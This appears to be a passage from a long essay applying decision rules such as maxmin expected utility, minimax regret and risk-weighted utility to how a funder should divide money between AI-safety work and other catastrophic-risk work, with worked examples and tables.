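The second figure is lower when x is below 7/15, and it rises as money moves to AI work. Above 7/15, the first figure is lower, and it falls as x increases. Maxmin expected utility therefore puts 7/15 of the budget, about 47%, into AI work, the same split that difference-making risk aversion produced with r(p) = p², and for a related reason. At this split, the money does 5.2 units of good in either state, so the funder doesn't need to know how likely each state is.

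| AI share | Expected good at 0.3 | Expected good at 0.7 | Maxmin score | Score with α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 5.15 | 5.35 | 5.15 | 5.2 |
| 47% (7/15) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0% | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

With α = 0.25, every AI share from 7/15 to 1 is equally good. In that range, the rule weights the credence of 0.3 by 0.75 and the credence of 0.7 by 0.25, which has the same effect as a single credence of 0.4, the tipping point under expected value. The funder gives 7/15 to AI work if α is lower than 0.25 and everything if it is higher, so a funder with α = 0.4 doesn't split despite being ambiguity-averse.

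### How much depends on the set

Splitting the money also requires a set with credences on both sides of 0.4. If the set runs from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected good is 4.5 + 1.5x at a credence of 0.5 and 3.1 + 4.5x at 0.7. Both rise with x, so the funder gives everything to AI work despite being unsure of the odds. If the set runs from 0.2 to 0.35, everything goes to other catastrophic-risk work.

Nothing else about the set affects the split under maxmin expected utility in this example. AI work receives 7/15 of the funding (47%) whether the set runs from 0.39 to 0.95 or from 0.05 to 0.41, although nearly all the credences in the first set favour AI work and nearly all those in the second favour other work. Raising the lower end of the first set from 0.39 to 0.41 increases the AI share from 47% to 100%.

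So the funder has to decide which forecasts to include. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. If Short means arrival by the end of 2035, that suggests a credence well above one half. The forecasts of the expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 implied a credence of about 0.2. A funder who includes both will split the funding. A funder who drops the panel because it has underestimated recent progress may not.

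Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet its conditions acts as if they had one particular set of probability distributions. An observer can therefore infer the set from that person's choices, but the theorem doesn't help a funder who is still undecided, because they have no such choices to infer it from.

Expected value has a sharper jump at the same place, from zero to 100%, which is a fair defense of the rule. But the funder adopted a set to avoid relying on a precise number, and the exact position of the set's lower end can now matter just as much.

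Ellsberg's decision rule reduces the influence of the least plausible forecasts. It takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility across the set of forecasts. The more confident the person is in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If the best estimate is 0.6 and the set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the funder puts the whole budget into AI work when the best estimate gets more than a third of the weight, and 7/15 of it otherwise. The funder therefore splits the budget only when they have very little confidence in 0.6.

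### Unequal baselines

Now suppose that Short is 1,000 units worse than Long without the funder's money. However the funder divides the budget, the world's expected value is lowest at the highest credence in Short, 0.7. Without the baselines, the total to maximise is 3.1 + 4.5x, so the whole budget goes to AI work. If Long is 1,000 units worse instead, the expected value is always lowest at a credence of 0.3. The total is then 5.9 − 1.5x, so the whole budget goes to other work.

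A small gap between the baselines changes the split but doesn't eliminate it. If Short is 4 units worse, 73% of the money goes to AI work under maxmin expected utility, because that share makes the two states equally good. At a gap of 8 units, the AI share reaches 100%. The real gap is probably far larger, so a funder who cares about how the world turns out again has little reason to split.

Buchak notes that other donors' giving matters under ambiguity aversion, as it does under risk aversion, so a small foundation that wants to reduce overall ambiguity should fund whichever side is neglected.

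### When splitting reduces ambiguity

Even with a flat baseline, splitting between two uncertain projects doesn't always reduce ambiguity. Buchak again considers the donor who has $200 to give to two charities, where each $100 does either 2 units of good or only 1. If the chance that each charity's approach works well could be anything from 25% to 75%, giving everything to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units.

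If both chances could be 25% at once, splitting has the same range, and the donor gains nothing. But suppose the donor knows the two chances add up to 100%, perhaps because the charities rely on rival theories of the same disease. If one chance is 25%, the other must be 75%, and splitting has an expected value of exactly 3. Splitting reduces ambiguity only when the probabilities constrain each other in this way. A risk-averse donor can benefit without this constraint, because splitting between two charities that succeed or fail independently lowers the risk.

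Short and Long meet Buchak's condition perfectly because their probabilities must add up to 1. Any forecast that lowers the credence in Short raises the credence in Long by the same amount, so it makes AI work look worse and other work look better.

Ambiguity about how well the projects work, by contrast, can move the whole budget from one kind of work to the other without splitting it. Suppose the funder is sure of the 0.6 credence but thinks that either kind of work might do anywhere from half to one and a half times as much good as the payoff table shows. Both could be at their worst together, so the lowest expected good for any split is half of 3.8 + 3x, which is highest when everything goes to AI work. If the funder instead thinks other work will do at least 90% of what the table shows, the lowest expected good is 3.40 for AI work and 3.42 for other work, so everything goes to other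 work.

When the date is also ambiguous, with credences from 0.3 to 0.7, the same doubts about effectiveness can lead a funder to give AI work more money. Maxmin expected utility then raises the AI share from 47% to 61%. Under this rule, the funder still tries to do equal good in Short and Long, and if AI work may be half as effective, the same protection in Short requires more money.

### Which work has the more ambiguous effect

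Greaves and colleagues regard estimates of the effects of work on nuclear war, biotechnology and advanced AI as largely guesswork, but think the evidence on asteroid defence constrains estimates of its cost-effectiveness fairly well. On their account, both sides of the funder's budget are therefore ambiguous, and the funder has to judge whether one is more ambiguous than the other.

Some critics think the evidence about AI is especially weak. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* contrasts climate research, which has validated models, historical evidence and precise concepts such as temperature, with the case for existential risk from misaligned AI, which relies on abstract arguments, rough analogies and ambiguous concepts such as "objectives" and "intelligence". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use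 numerical extinction forecasts. Informed opinion seems divided. In the national security survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

These points mostly concern the size of the danger, but a funder needs to know how a grant would change it. A smoke alarm's effect on the chance of dying in a fire can be fairly clear even if the chance of a fire is unknown. The comparison with climate change also has little bearing on engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which have no validated models of that kind.

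Specialists are more optimistic about what AI grants can achieve. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked about research to make AI reliable and secure, and 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable. That is evidence that useful work exists, but the 52 could have disagreed about which direction was promising, and none of them had to say how much a given sum would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

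Funders could get more useful evidence by asking several teams with different models of the danger to estimate how much the same grant would lower the chance of catastrophe. The range of estimates would measure the ambiguity, and the lowest would matter most to a very cautious funder. It would also help to test the intermediate steps between a grant and a lower risk. A biosecurity group can place disguised orders for dangerous DNA and count how many a screening company catches. An AI laboratory can hire people to attack its safeguards, but safeguards that hold up on today's model may fail on a much more capable one. There are hardly any comparable tests for nuclear diplomacy.

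Pandemic projects with a measurable product therefore probably have the least ambiguous effects of the three, though nobody has observed how they perform against a pathogen that could end civilisation. The effects of nuclear policy work may be no clearer than those of AI work. An ambiguity-averse funder should compare individual projects, because those labelled "other catastrophic-risk work" differ in how ambiguous their effects are.

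### Steady improvement and the value of the world

Ambiguity aversion can also turn a funder against both kinds of catastrophic-risk work. Buchak's steady programme is almost certain to add one unit of value, while existential insurance and the existential lottery ticket depend on changing a probability by one percentage point. If that change could be anything from half a point to one and a half points, either existential programme adds between 0.5 and 1.5 units. It then scores 0.5 under maxmin expected utility and 0.75 with α = 0.25, so the steady programme wins in both cases.

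Ambiguity aversion is the only attitude Buchak considers that can favour steady improvement over both existential programmes when all three have the same average value. Risk aversion alone favours the insurance. For a person with both attitudes, the choice depends on which is stronger. With r(p) = p² and a 5% starting chance of disaster, the insurance scores 0.95 if the person also looks only at the worst case, slightly less than the steady programme's 1.00. With α = 0.25, the insurance scores higher, at 1.43.

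Buchak's comparison treats the original chance of disaster as known and makes only the programme's effect ambiguous. Greaves and colleagues object that the level of extinction risk humanity faces is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to expect that work to reduce it will make the value of the world more ambiguous. Such work might make it less ambiguous. Suppose the chance of a disaster worth −100 is somewhere between 5% and 25%, the world is worth 0 otherwise, and a programme cuts the chance by a tenth. The world's expected value then goes from between −25 and −5 to between −22.5 and −4.5, which raises the lowest value by 2.5 and narrows the range.

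A funder who applies maxmin expected utility to the world as a whole would prefer this programme to one that adds 1.5 units for certain. Another funder could have the same evidence and use the same rule, but apply it only to the programme's own contribution. That contribution is between 0.5 and 2.5 units, so this funder would score the programme at its worst case of 0.5 and prefer the certain 1.5.

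### Ambiguity in the difference one makes

Greaves and colleagues call the second attitude difference-making ambiguity aversion. In their example, Catalina wants to improve government policy after an election that either of two parties might win. She can build relationships only before the vote, and the stronger her relationship with the winner, the more good she can do. If she dislikes ambiguity in her own influence, she will build relationships with both parties. If she dislikes ambiguity in how well the country does, she will tend to build one only with the party that would govern worse without her. The 7/15 split is like building relationships with both parties.

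Like difference-making risk aversion, ambiguity aversion can leave a group worse off. Suppose Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of Ellsberg's two urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves the equivalent of 10.5. If both choose the same urn, exactly one will win, so choosing the unknown urn would certainly save the equivalent of half a life more.

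Suppose the women's credences that a ball from the unknown urn will be black range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under maxmin expected utility, each woman scores the known urn at 5 and the unknown one at 4.2, so both choose the known urn, as they would for any bonus below 2.5 lives. Greaves and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity aversion, too, conflicts with pure benevolence. If the women cared about ambiguity in the total number of lives saved, each would have reason to choose the unknown urn once the other had.

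With credences from 0.3 to 0.7, the AI and biosecurity funders from the previous section would again both hedge, and together would do less good than if each had stayed in its own field. The AI funder would hedge for a loss of up to 0.8 units, compared with 0.32 under risk aversion, so the joint loss can be larger.

Greaves and colleagues also object that difference-making risk aversion can select stochastically dominated options, but this objection doesn't apply to alpha-maximin. If one option dominates another on every probability function in the set, it also has the higher expected value on every function, so alpha-maximin will prefer it. The 7/15 split isn't dominated in this sense, because a larger AI share has a lower expected value at a credence of 0.3 and a smaller one has a lower expected value at 0.7. Adding uncertainty about things unconnected with the date, such as distant galaxies,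 doesn't change that. Someone who splits because the date is ambiguous therefore has a better defence than someone who splits at a credence of exactly 0.6 because they are risk-averse about their own contribution.

### Changing plans and refusing information

The most persistent objections concern what happens when the funder learns something new. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow has a two-thirds chance of winning, so it is worth 6.7. A bet that pays 10 on black or yellow is worth only 3.3 under maxmin expected utility, because there may be no yellow balls. A person using the rule therefore plans to bet on red or yellow.

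Then the person learns that the ball isn't yellow. If they update every function in the set by Bayes' rule, red now has a worst-case value of zero, because there may be no red balls, while black is still worth 3.3. They switch to black. If they don't foresee the switch, they may pay a small fee for a plan they won't carry out, and end up with a bet they could have had without the fee. If they do, they may refuse to find out whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.

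A funder could behave in the same way. Suppose the funder's credence in Short is precisely 0.6 and a forecaster is about to announce "early" or "late". In either state, the chance that the forecaster is right could be anything from 30% to 90%. After "early", the funder's credences in Short run from 0.39 to 0.93, and after "late" they run from 0.14 to 0.78. Both ranges extend above and below 0.4, so the funder moves from 100% AI work to the 7/15 split whatever the forecaster says. Before the announcement, the funder expects that move to lose 1.6 units of good, and would give up almost that much to avoid hearing the forecast.

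One proposed solution is to hold to the original plan. Some theorists propose that when people get new information, they should discard the probability functions that would make them abandon the plan. Here the funder would ignore the possibility that the forecaster is right less than 31% of the time if the forecast is "early", or more than 69% of the time if it is "late". Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should respond to evidence, not to what someone had planned to do. They also show that holding to a plan can let sunk costs influence decisions. In one of their examples, a person bets on red if they have already paid to improve the prize for yellow, and on black if they haven't, although the payment can no longer make any difference.

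Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory of ambiguity can't fully do three attractive things at once: allow every attitude to ambiguity, judge each decision only by what is still possible, and ensure that people carry out their original plans. Siniscalchi gives up the last. On this view, information still has value, but committing to a plan is sometimes worth more. A foundation could sign multi-year AI grants before hearing the forecast, which would remove its reason to avoid the forecast. But the forecast could no longer affect how that money is spent, so this solution works best when the funder is right to distrust the forecaster.

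In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) questions whether there is any inconsistency. A plan covers the news a person actually expects, and theorists often make the wrong assumptions about what that news is. For example, someone betting on a ball drawn from an urn may not expect to be told whether it is yellow. In that case, they don't break their plan if they change their mind after being told. Hill also proves that, when the analysis uses the news people actually expect, those who follow maxmin expected utility refuse information only if accepting it would spoil other information they were going to get.

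If the funder really expects the forecaster to say "early" or "late", Hill's approach requires today's beliefs to fit the beliefs the funder expects to have afterwards. The two later sets of credences, combined with the range of chances that the forecaster says "early", imply credences in Short today from about 0.26 to 0.87. A funder with that set already puts 7/15 into AI work and has no reason to avoid the forecast. This restores consistency, but the funder must give up the precise credence of 0.6, and an unreliable forecaster can make the budget more cautious before giving a forecast.

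## Maximin and minimax regret

A funder who uses a credal set still has to decide which credences belong in it. Maximin and minimax regret don't require that decision because neither uses probabilities. The funder lists the possible states, works out how much good each option would do in each one, and compares the results.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. If u(f(s)) is the utility of what option f produces in state s, the score of f is

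V(f) = min over s of u(f(s))

and the funder picks the option with the highest score. Maxmin expected utility becomes the same rule if the credal set contains every credence from 0 to 1. Risk-weighted expected utility approaches it as the funder becomes more cautious, because less and less weight is left for anything above the worst outcome.

### Three ways to apply maximin

When outcomes are measured by added good, maximin again recommends giving 7/15 of the funding (47%) to AI work, because any other split does less than 5.2 units of good in one of the two states. A funder who follows maximin will choose this split even if they are 99% sure of Short, although funding only AI work would do 9.9 units of expected good.

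When maximin is applied to the state of the world, it stops recommending a split if one timeline is far worse than the other. Like the other cautious rules, it then allocates all the funding to the work that helps more in the worse timeline.

But humanity could go extinct in either state, whatever a single funder does. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every split, and of leaving the money in the bank, so maximin ranks all these options equally. A common repair is to break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but if the only other outcome is survival, the options tie again.

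Measuring added good can run into the same problem. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ord says he can't quite rule out that transformative AI already exists in secret, though he thinks it unlikely. If it does, today's grants may come too late to add anything. A funder who lists this as a third state will give every split a worst result of zero.

Buchak points out another odd consequence of maximin. Suppose the world is worth −100 after a nuclear war, and a health programme would add one unit of good whether or not the war happens. The programme raises the worst outcome to −99. Work that makes the war less likely leaves the worst outcome at −100, unless it removes the possibility. Maximin therefore favours the health programme, on the reasoning that if a nuclear war might kill everyone, "at least we'll all be healthier". Cutting the chance of war from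 5% to 0.001% has no value under this rule, while cutting it from 0.001% to zero is worth 100 units.

### Where maximin has defenders

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for a society that makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. He thought the rule made sense when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care very little about getting more than the minimum it guarantees, and could suffer an intolerable outcome if they chose anything else. He didn't recommend it for everyday choices.

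In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. He added that the threats must be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions that cost–benefit analysis can't settle, observes that everyone working on the subject seems to accept this requirement. There is less agreement on other points. For example, *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

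The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad guide to regulation. But he says it may be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe, as long as eliminating the danger doesn't cost too much or sacrifice very large benefits.

A funder dividing a budget doesn't meet these conditions. If the outcomes are amounts of added good, the worst result of funding only AI work is 2 units, which is disappointing but tolerable, and anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes has good reason to care about doing 10 units of good instead of 5.2. If the outcomes are states of the world, extinction is intolerable, but no split of the budget can rule it out. The defences suit a government that could remove a danger completely by banning something, but not a donor who can only make the danger a little less likely.

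A funder drawn to worst-case reasoning can give the worst case extra weight without giving it all the weight. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two grounds for worst-case reasoning, ambiguity aversion and the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Either can be adapted to this milder approach, but Buchak thinks the second is the better basis for the precautionary principle. For a funder who accepts the second, the milder approach leads back to risk-weighted expected utility.

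### Minimax regret

Regret, in decision theory, is the difference between the good an option does in a state and the most good that any available option would have done there. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. The greatest regret of option f is

R(f) = max over s of [max over g of u(g(s)) − u(f(s))]

where g ranges over all the available options.

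In Short, the best the funder could have done is 10 units, by putting everything into AI work. A split with AI share x does 1 + 9x, so its regret is 9(1 − x). In Long, the best is 8 units and the split does 8 − 6x, so its regret is 6x. Moving money to AI work lowers the first figure and raises the second. They are equal when 15x = 9, so the best AI share is 0.6 and the greatest regret is 3.6 units. (The running example also has a credence of 0.6 in Short, but that is a coincidence.)

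| AI share | Good in Short | Good in Long | Regret in Short | Regret in Long | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 47% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0% | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

AI work gets more funding under minimax regret than under maximin because neglecting it is the bigger mistake. A funder who ignores AI work loses 9 units if AI comes early, while one who ignores everything else loses 6 if AI comes late.

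Unlike maximin, minimax regret gives the same answer whichever timeline is worse. If Short starts 1,000 units lower, both the split's total and the best available total fall by 1,000, so the difference between them is still 9(1 − x). The value of distant galaxies cancels in the same way. The possibility that AI has already arrived and no grant can help doesn't change the answer either, since every split has zero regret in that state.

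The baselines cancel only if a unit of value adds the same utility in a good world as in a bad one. If utility is the square root of the world's total value, and the baselines are 900 in Short and 100 in Long, the AI share falls to about a third.

Manski's *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains the appeal of minimax regret. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state, and that maximum measures how much harm the decision-maker's ignorance can do. The paper also notes that minimax regret and maximin agree in special cases, particularly when the best achievable outcome is the same in every state. If Long had a baseline 2 units higher than Short, the best total would be 10 in both, and maximin would also choose 60%.

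Minimax regret can still fail to choose between splits if the funder defines the states so finely that each one settles whether humanity survives under each split. Suppose humanity survives in one state only if the whole budget goes to AI work, and in another only if it all goes to pandemics. Every split then has the same maximum regret, because in at least one state it loses the entire future when another split would have saved it. To get the 60% share, the funder has to count a lower chance of catastrophe as the payoff. The funder then has to estimate how much grants reduce that chance, even though the rule doesn't require a probability of Short.

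### Dividing patients between two treatments

The economist Charles Manski has studied much the same problem in medicine and public policy. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that they all live or all die, or give each treatment to half the population, so that exactly half survive. The minimax-regret choice is the even division, though Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course.

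An existential-risk budget can be divided as easily as the patients can, but no split can ensure that half of humanity outlives an AI takeover. Manski recognises a similar limit in climate policy, where governments could set different emissions rules for different firms and households, but everybody would live with the same climate. Splitting the budget gives a funder a smaller reduction in risk that depends less on the date.

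Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula. Suppose treatment A does between L_A and U_A units of good on average, treatment B does between L_B and U_B, and either could be the better one. Minimax regret then assigns treatment B the share

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

In the running example, AI work does between 2 and 10 units and other work does between 1 and 8. Other work therefore gets (8 − 2) / [(8 − 2) + (10 − 1)] = 6/15, or 40%, and AI work again gets 60%.

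This formula applies to a funder who knows less than the one in the example. It allows every combination of results within the two ranges, including both kinds of work doing badly together. Maximin then puts all the money into AI work instead of splitting it, because AI work's lower limit is 2 and the other work's is 1. So the funder needs to know that the two kinds of work fail in opposite states to arrive at the 47% split, but not the 60% split.

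The formula also shows how much a funder's greatest regret increases if it refuses to split. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) derives the greatest regret under the best division, which for possible losses of 9 and 6 is 9 × 6 / (9 + 6) = 3.6. The better all-or-nothing choice has a greatest regret of 6.

Manski's second reason for dividing patients is that an agency can learn from the results. In one illustration, a school district knows that its students complete 2.7 grades of high school on average. A new preparatory programme could produce any average from 0 to 4. Minimax regret assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of students to the programme. As results come in, the range narrows, and the share rises to 40% after a year and 100% after four. Existential-risk funders get too little feedback to learn so quickly.

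On the other hand, they avoid the objection that a society may want to treat equal people equally, which Manski (2025) considers in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*. Everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of extinction, whereas when two patients with x-pox receive different treatments, one of them dies.

### Using a range of credences

Most funders know something about when AI might arrive, and a range of credences lets them use it. At each credence, a split's shortfall is how much less expected good it does than the best split at that credence. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, the best split at 0.3 puts everything into other work, and a split with AI share x falls short of it by 1.5x. At 0.7, the best split puts everything into AI work, and the shortfall is 4.5(1 − x). The shortfall at credences in between never exceeds the larger of these two. The largest shortfall is therefore smallest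 when the two are equal, at x = 0.75, where the funder loses at most about 1.1 units of expected good.

Maxmin expected utility gave AI work 47% for the same range, and for almost any other range with credences on both sides of 0.4. The AI share under minimax expected regret depends much more on where the range lies. If the lowest credence is l and the highest is h, with 0.4 between them, the share is (h − 0.4)/(h − l). A range from 0.39 to 0.95 gives 98%, and one from 0.05 to 0.41 gives 3%. Raising the lower end of the first range to 0.41 moves the share from 98% to 100%, whereas under maxmin expected utility it jumps from 47% to 100%. A funder using minimax expected regret can therefore worry less about whether to include one more forecast.

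The split depends on what the funder chooses to measure regret against. The 75% share comes from a comparison with someone who knew the right credence but not the date. Against someone who knew the date, the expected regret is 2.7 + 1.5x at a credence of 0.3 and 6.3 − 4.5x at 0.7. These are equal at x = 0.6, so the range makes no difference to the split. The first comparison seems fairer for a funder whose problem is conflicting forecasts, because nobody could have known the date.

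### Options the funder won't choose

A standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the other options rank, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose someone proposes a network of shelters that could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter. It would take decades to build and need the funder's whole budget. It would do 14 units of good in Long and nothing in Short.

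The funder rejects the shelters because they have a regret of 10 in Short. But the option of funding them raises the best achievable result in Long from 8 to 14, so the regret of an ordinary split there rises from 6x to 6 + 6x. This equals the regret in Short, 9(1 − x), at x = 0.2, so the AI share falls from 60% to 20% even though the shelters get no money. The proposal wouldn't affect a funder who maximises expected value at a credence of 0.6, or one who applies maximin to added good.

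Regret measures missed opportunities, and the shelters are a real one. This explains why the greatest regret should rise, but not why the funder should move two fifths of the budget out of AI work. Under this rule, applicants could also influence a foundation's grants by submitting proposals they know it will refuse. A foundation that uses the rule should at least settle its list of serious options before calculating any regrets.

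### Ord's objection

Wiblin's summary of the interview with Ord lists 14 common errors about AI timelines, including choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact. For example, Ord would feel awful about the wasted years if he finished a book manuscript and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he thinks people let the chance of feeling like "a chump" guide them, which no textbook on rationality recommends. He has the same worry about the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's alternative approach to building safe AI, which could look pointless if AI arrives next year but might make a treaty possible if it takes eight years.

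The reasoning Ord criticises differs from textbook minimax regret. The person who drops the book is thinking only about the mistake of writing one that comes too late to matter, while the formal rule also counts the mistake of giving up a book that would have had time to matter. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good regardless of when AI arrives, and the book does 10 units if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. The largest possible regret is 1 for writing the book and 9 for choosing the quick project. An author who must choose one of them and follows minimax regret therefore writes the book, as Ord would.

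The two approaches disagree when the advantage is smaller. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, expected value favours the book if its success is worth more than 1.25 quick projects, while minimax regret requires more than two. For a choice between two whole projects in two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely, so someone with good reason to put early arrival at 20% ignores that estimate by using minimax regret.

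### A funder who can't defend any probability

Ord's calculation depends on the 20% figure, and a funder may be unable to explain to a trustee why it isn't 50%. The funder can still say that a 60% AI share will come within 3.6 units of the best possible result in both states, and that no other split offers a better guarantee. This holds regardless of whose forecast is right or which timeline leaves the world worse off. An expected-value maximiser can object that at every credence except 0.4, putting the whole budget on one side would do more expected good, but the funder can accept this and still not know which side to choose.

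This is a good answer for a funder who has no view. Few funders are in that position after reading the forecasts, which could support credences from about 0.2 to 0.8. For that range, minimax expected regret gives an AI share of 67% and lowers the most the funder can lose to 2 units of expected good. The share is 60% with no information and 75% with a range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a funder who is unsure how much they know doesn't face a drastic choice.

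Doing without probabilities, however, makes the choice of states matter more. Suppose a critic adds a state in which AI work backfires by speeding up a race between companies, doing 10 units of harm while other work does 8 units of good. The regret in that state is 18x, and the AI share under minimax regret drops from 60% to a third, whether the chance of a backfire is one in three or one in a million. The funder has to decide whether a backfire is realistic enough to include, which seems hard to do without a rough idea of its probability.

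## What several rules say about the same projects

Rules that use probabilities can allow for how unlikely a backfire is, but they need an estimate of the chance. That estimate matters a great deal in the main attempt to score existential-risk projects under many rules, which Laura Duffy made in 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*

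### Duffy's projects and rules

Duffy scores two imaginary existential-risk projects alongside charities that work on malaria, road safety and farmed animals. The "risky" project has a large expected effect, but it probably does nothing and could easily do harm. The "conservative" project has a smaller expected effect but is more likely to work and less likely to backfire. Each has a near-term version, with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years before some other event cancels them, and a long-term version, with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. These horizons are not estimates of when AI will arrive, and neither project is specifically about AI.

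A companion report that Duffy wrote for Rethink Priorities gives explicit chances for twelve projects costing $100 million each, counting only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of them do almost the same expected good in very different ways. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

| | Safer project | Riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lowering existential risk | 81% | 11% |
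| Chance of no effect | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of raising existential risk | 9% | 9% |
| Basis points of risk removed per $1 billion, if it helps | 5 to 15 | 50 to 150 |
| Size of any harm, relative to that benefit | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Expected years of healthy life per $1,000 | 844 | 806 |

The two projects are equally likely to backfire, but the riskier one is much less likely to help and would do far more damage if it backfired.

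Duffy's main model compares expected value with four other approaches. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) applies to the state of the world. Difference-making REU applies the same rule to the good a project adds, and weighted linear utility also considers only added good. These last two credit a project only with catastrophes it actually averts and penalise it for any it causes. The fourth approach, "expected difference made", values a lower risk in itself but gives extra weight to the worst estimates of how the project changes that risk, a form of ambiguity aversion. Duffy also tries adding ambiguity aversion to REU.

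### Weighted linear utility

REU weights outcomes by their rank from worst to best. Weighted linear utility, which Bottomley and Williamson defend in *Rational risk-aversion* (2023), weights them by their size. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and adds vᵢ units of good, the score is

WLU = Σ pᵢ w(vᵢ) vᵢ / Σ pᵢ w(vᵢ)

The weights in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* are

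- for gains: w(v) = 1 / (1 + v^c)
- for losses: w(v) = 2 − 1 / (1 + |v|^c)

A higher c means more caution. With c = 0.1, a loss of 1,000 units gets five times the weight of an equal gain. At 100 trillion units, roughly the life-years of 8 billion people over 12,500 years, the loss gets about 51 times the weight. A project that could either avert or cause extinction therefore needs a much better ratio of benefit to harm than one with smaller stakes.

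The running example has no losses, so only the first weight matters. With c = 0.1, the whole budget goes to AI work. With c = 1, the best split satisfies

(2 + 9x) / (9 − 6x) = 1.5,

so AI work gets 64%, and the money adds about 6.8 units in Short and 4.2 in Long. But this answer depends on the unit of measurement. If the funder measured the same good in units ten times as large, the AI share would rise to 89%. Anyone who uses these weights has to justify the unit as well as the value of c.

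### The scores

The table shows Duffy's results for the long-term projects and for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Scores are in powers of ten, so 5.0 means that $1,000 does 100,000 units of good, and −5.3 means that it does about 200,000 units of harm. Units can differ between rules, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same row. The difference-making REU and weighted linear utility scores use moderate settings.

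| Rule | Risky project | Conservative project | Malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| REU | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| REU with stronger ambiguity aversion | −4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Difference-making REU | −5.3 | −3.8 | 1.2 |
| Weighted linear utility | −5.4 | −3.8 | 1.1 |
| Expected difference made, weaker ambiguity aversion | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Expected difference made, stronger ambiguity aversion | −5.1 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

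Shortening the horizon makes the existential-risk scores roughly 100 times smaller but never changes their sign. A funder who is unsure how long the benefits last can therefore still use the model to tell whether a given rule favours a project over doing nothing.

Without ambiguity aversion, REU ranks the two existential-risk projects the same way expected value does, with the risky one about 2.5 times as good as the other. This usually happens when nearly all the value depends on whether humanity survives. But both projects lose some of their lead over the malaria charity. The risky project is about 5,000 times as good as the charity under expected value and about 1,000 times as good under REU.

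### Why scores turn negative

The negative scores come from the chance that a project does harm. A project that could only succeed or achieve nothing would never score below zero under any of these rules, however cautious the funder was.

Suppose a project has a chance a of averting a catastrophe and a chance b of causing one, and a catastrophe is worth −V. Its score under difference-making REU is

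V × [r(a) − (1 − r(1 − b))].

If a is one in 10,000 and r(p) = p², the first term is one in 100 million and the second is about 2b, so the rule shrinks a small chance of success almost to nothing and roughly doubles a small chance of harm. The project is better than nothing only if b is below one in 200 million, which means it must be more than 20,000 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one.

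Duffy's settings are less risk-averse than r(p) = p². Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. A funder with r(p) = p² requires 10%, and one with Duffy's moderate setting requires 5%. But Rethink Priorities reports that even a funder who requires only 3% would reject every existential-risk project in the model. If that funder's risk function is a power of p, the power is about 1.3, and a project with one chance in 10,000 of averting a catastrophe must be about 24 times as likely to avert one as to cause one.

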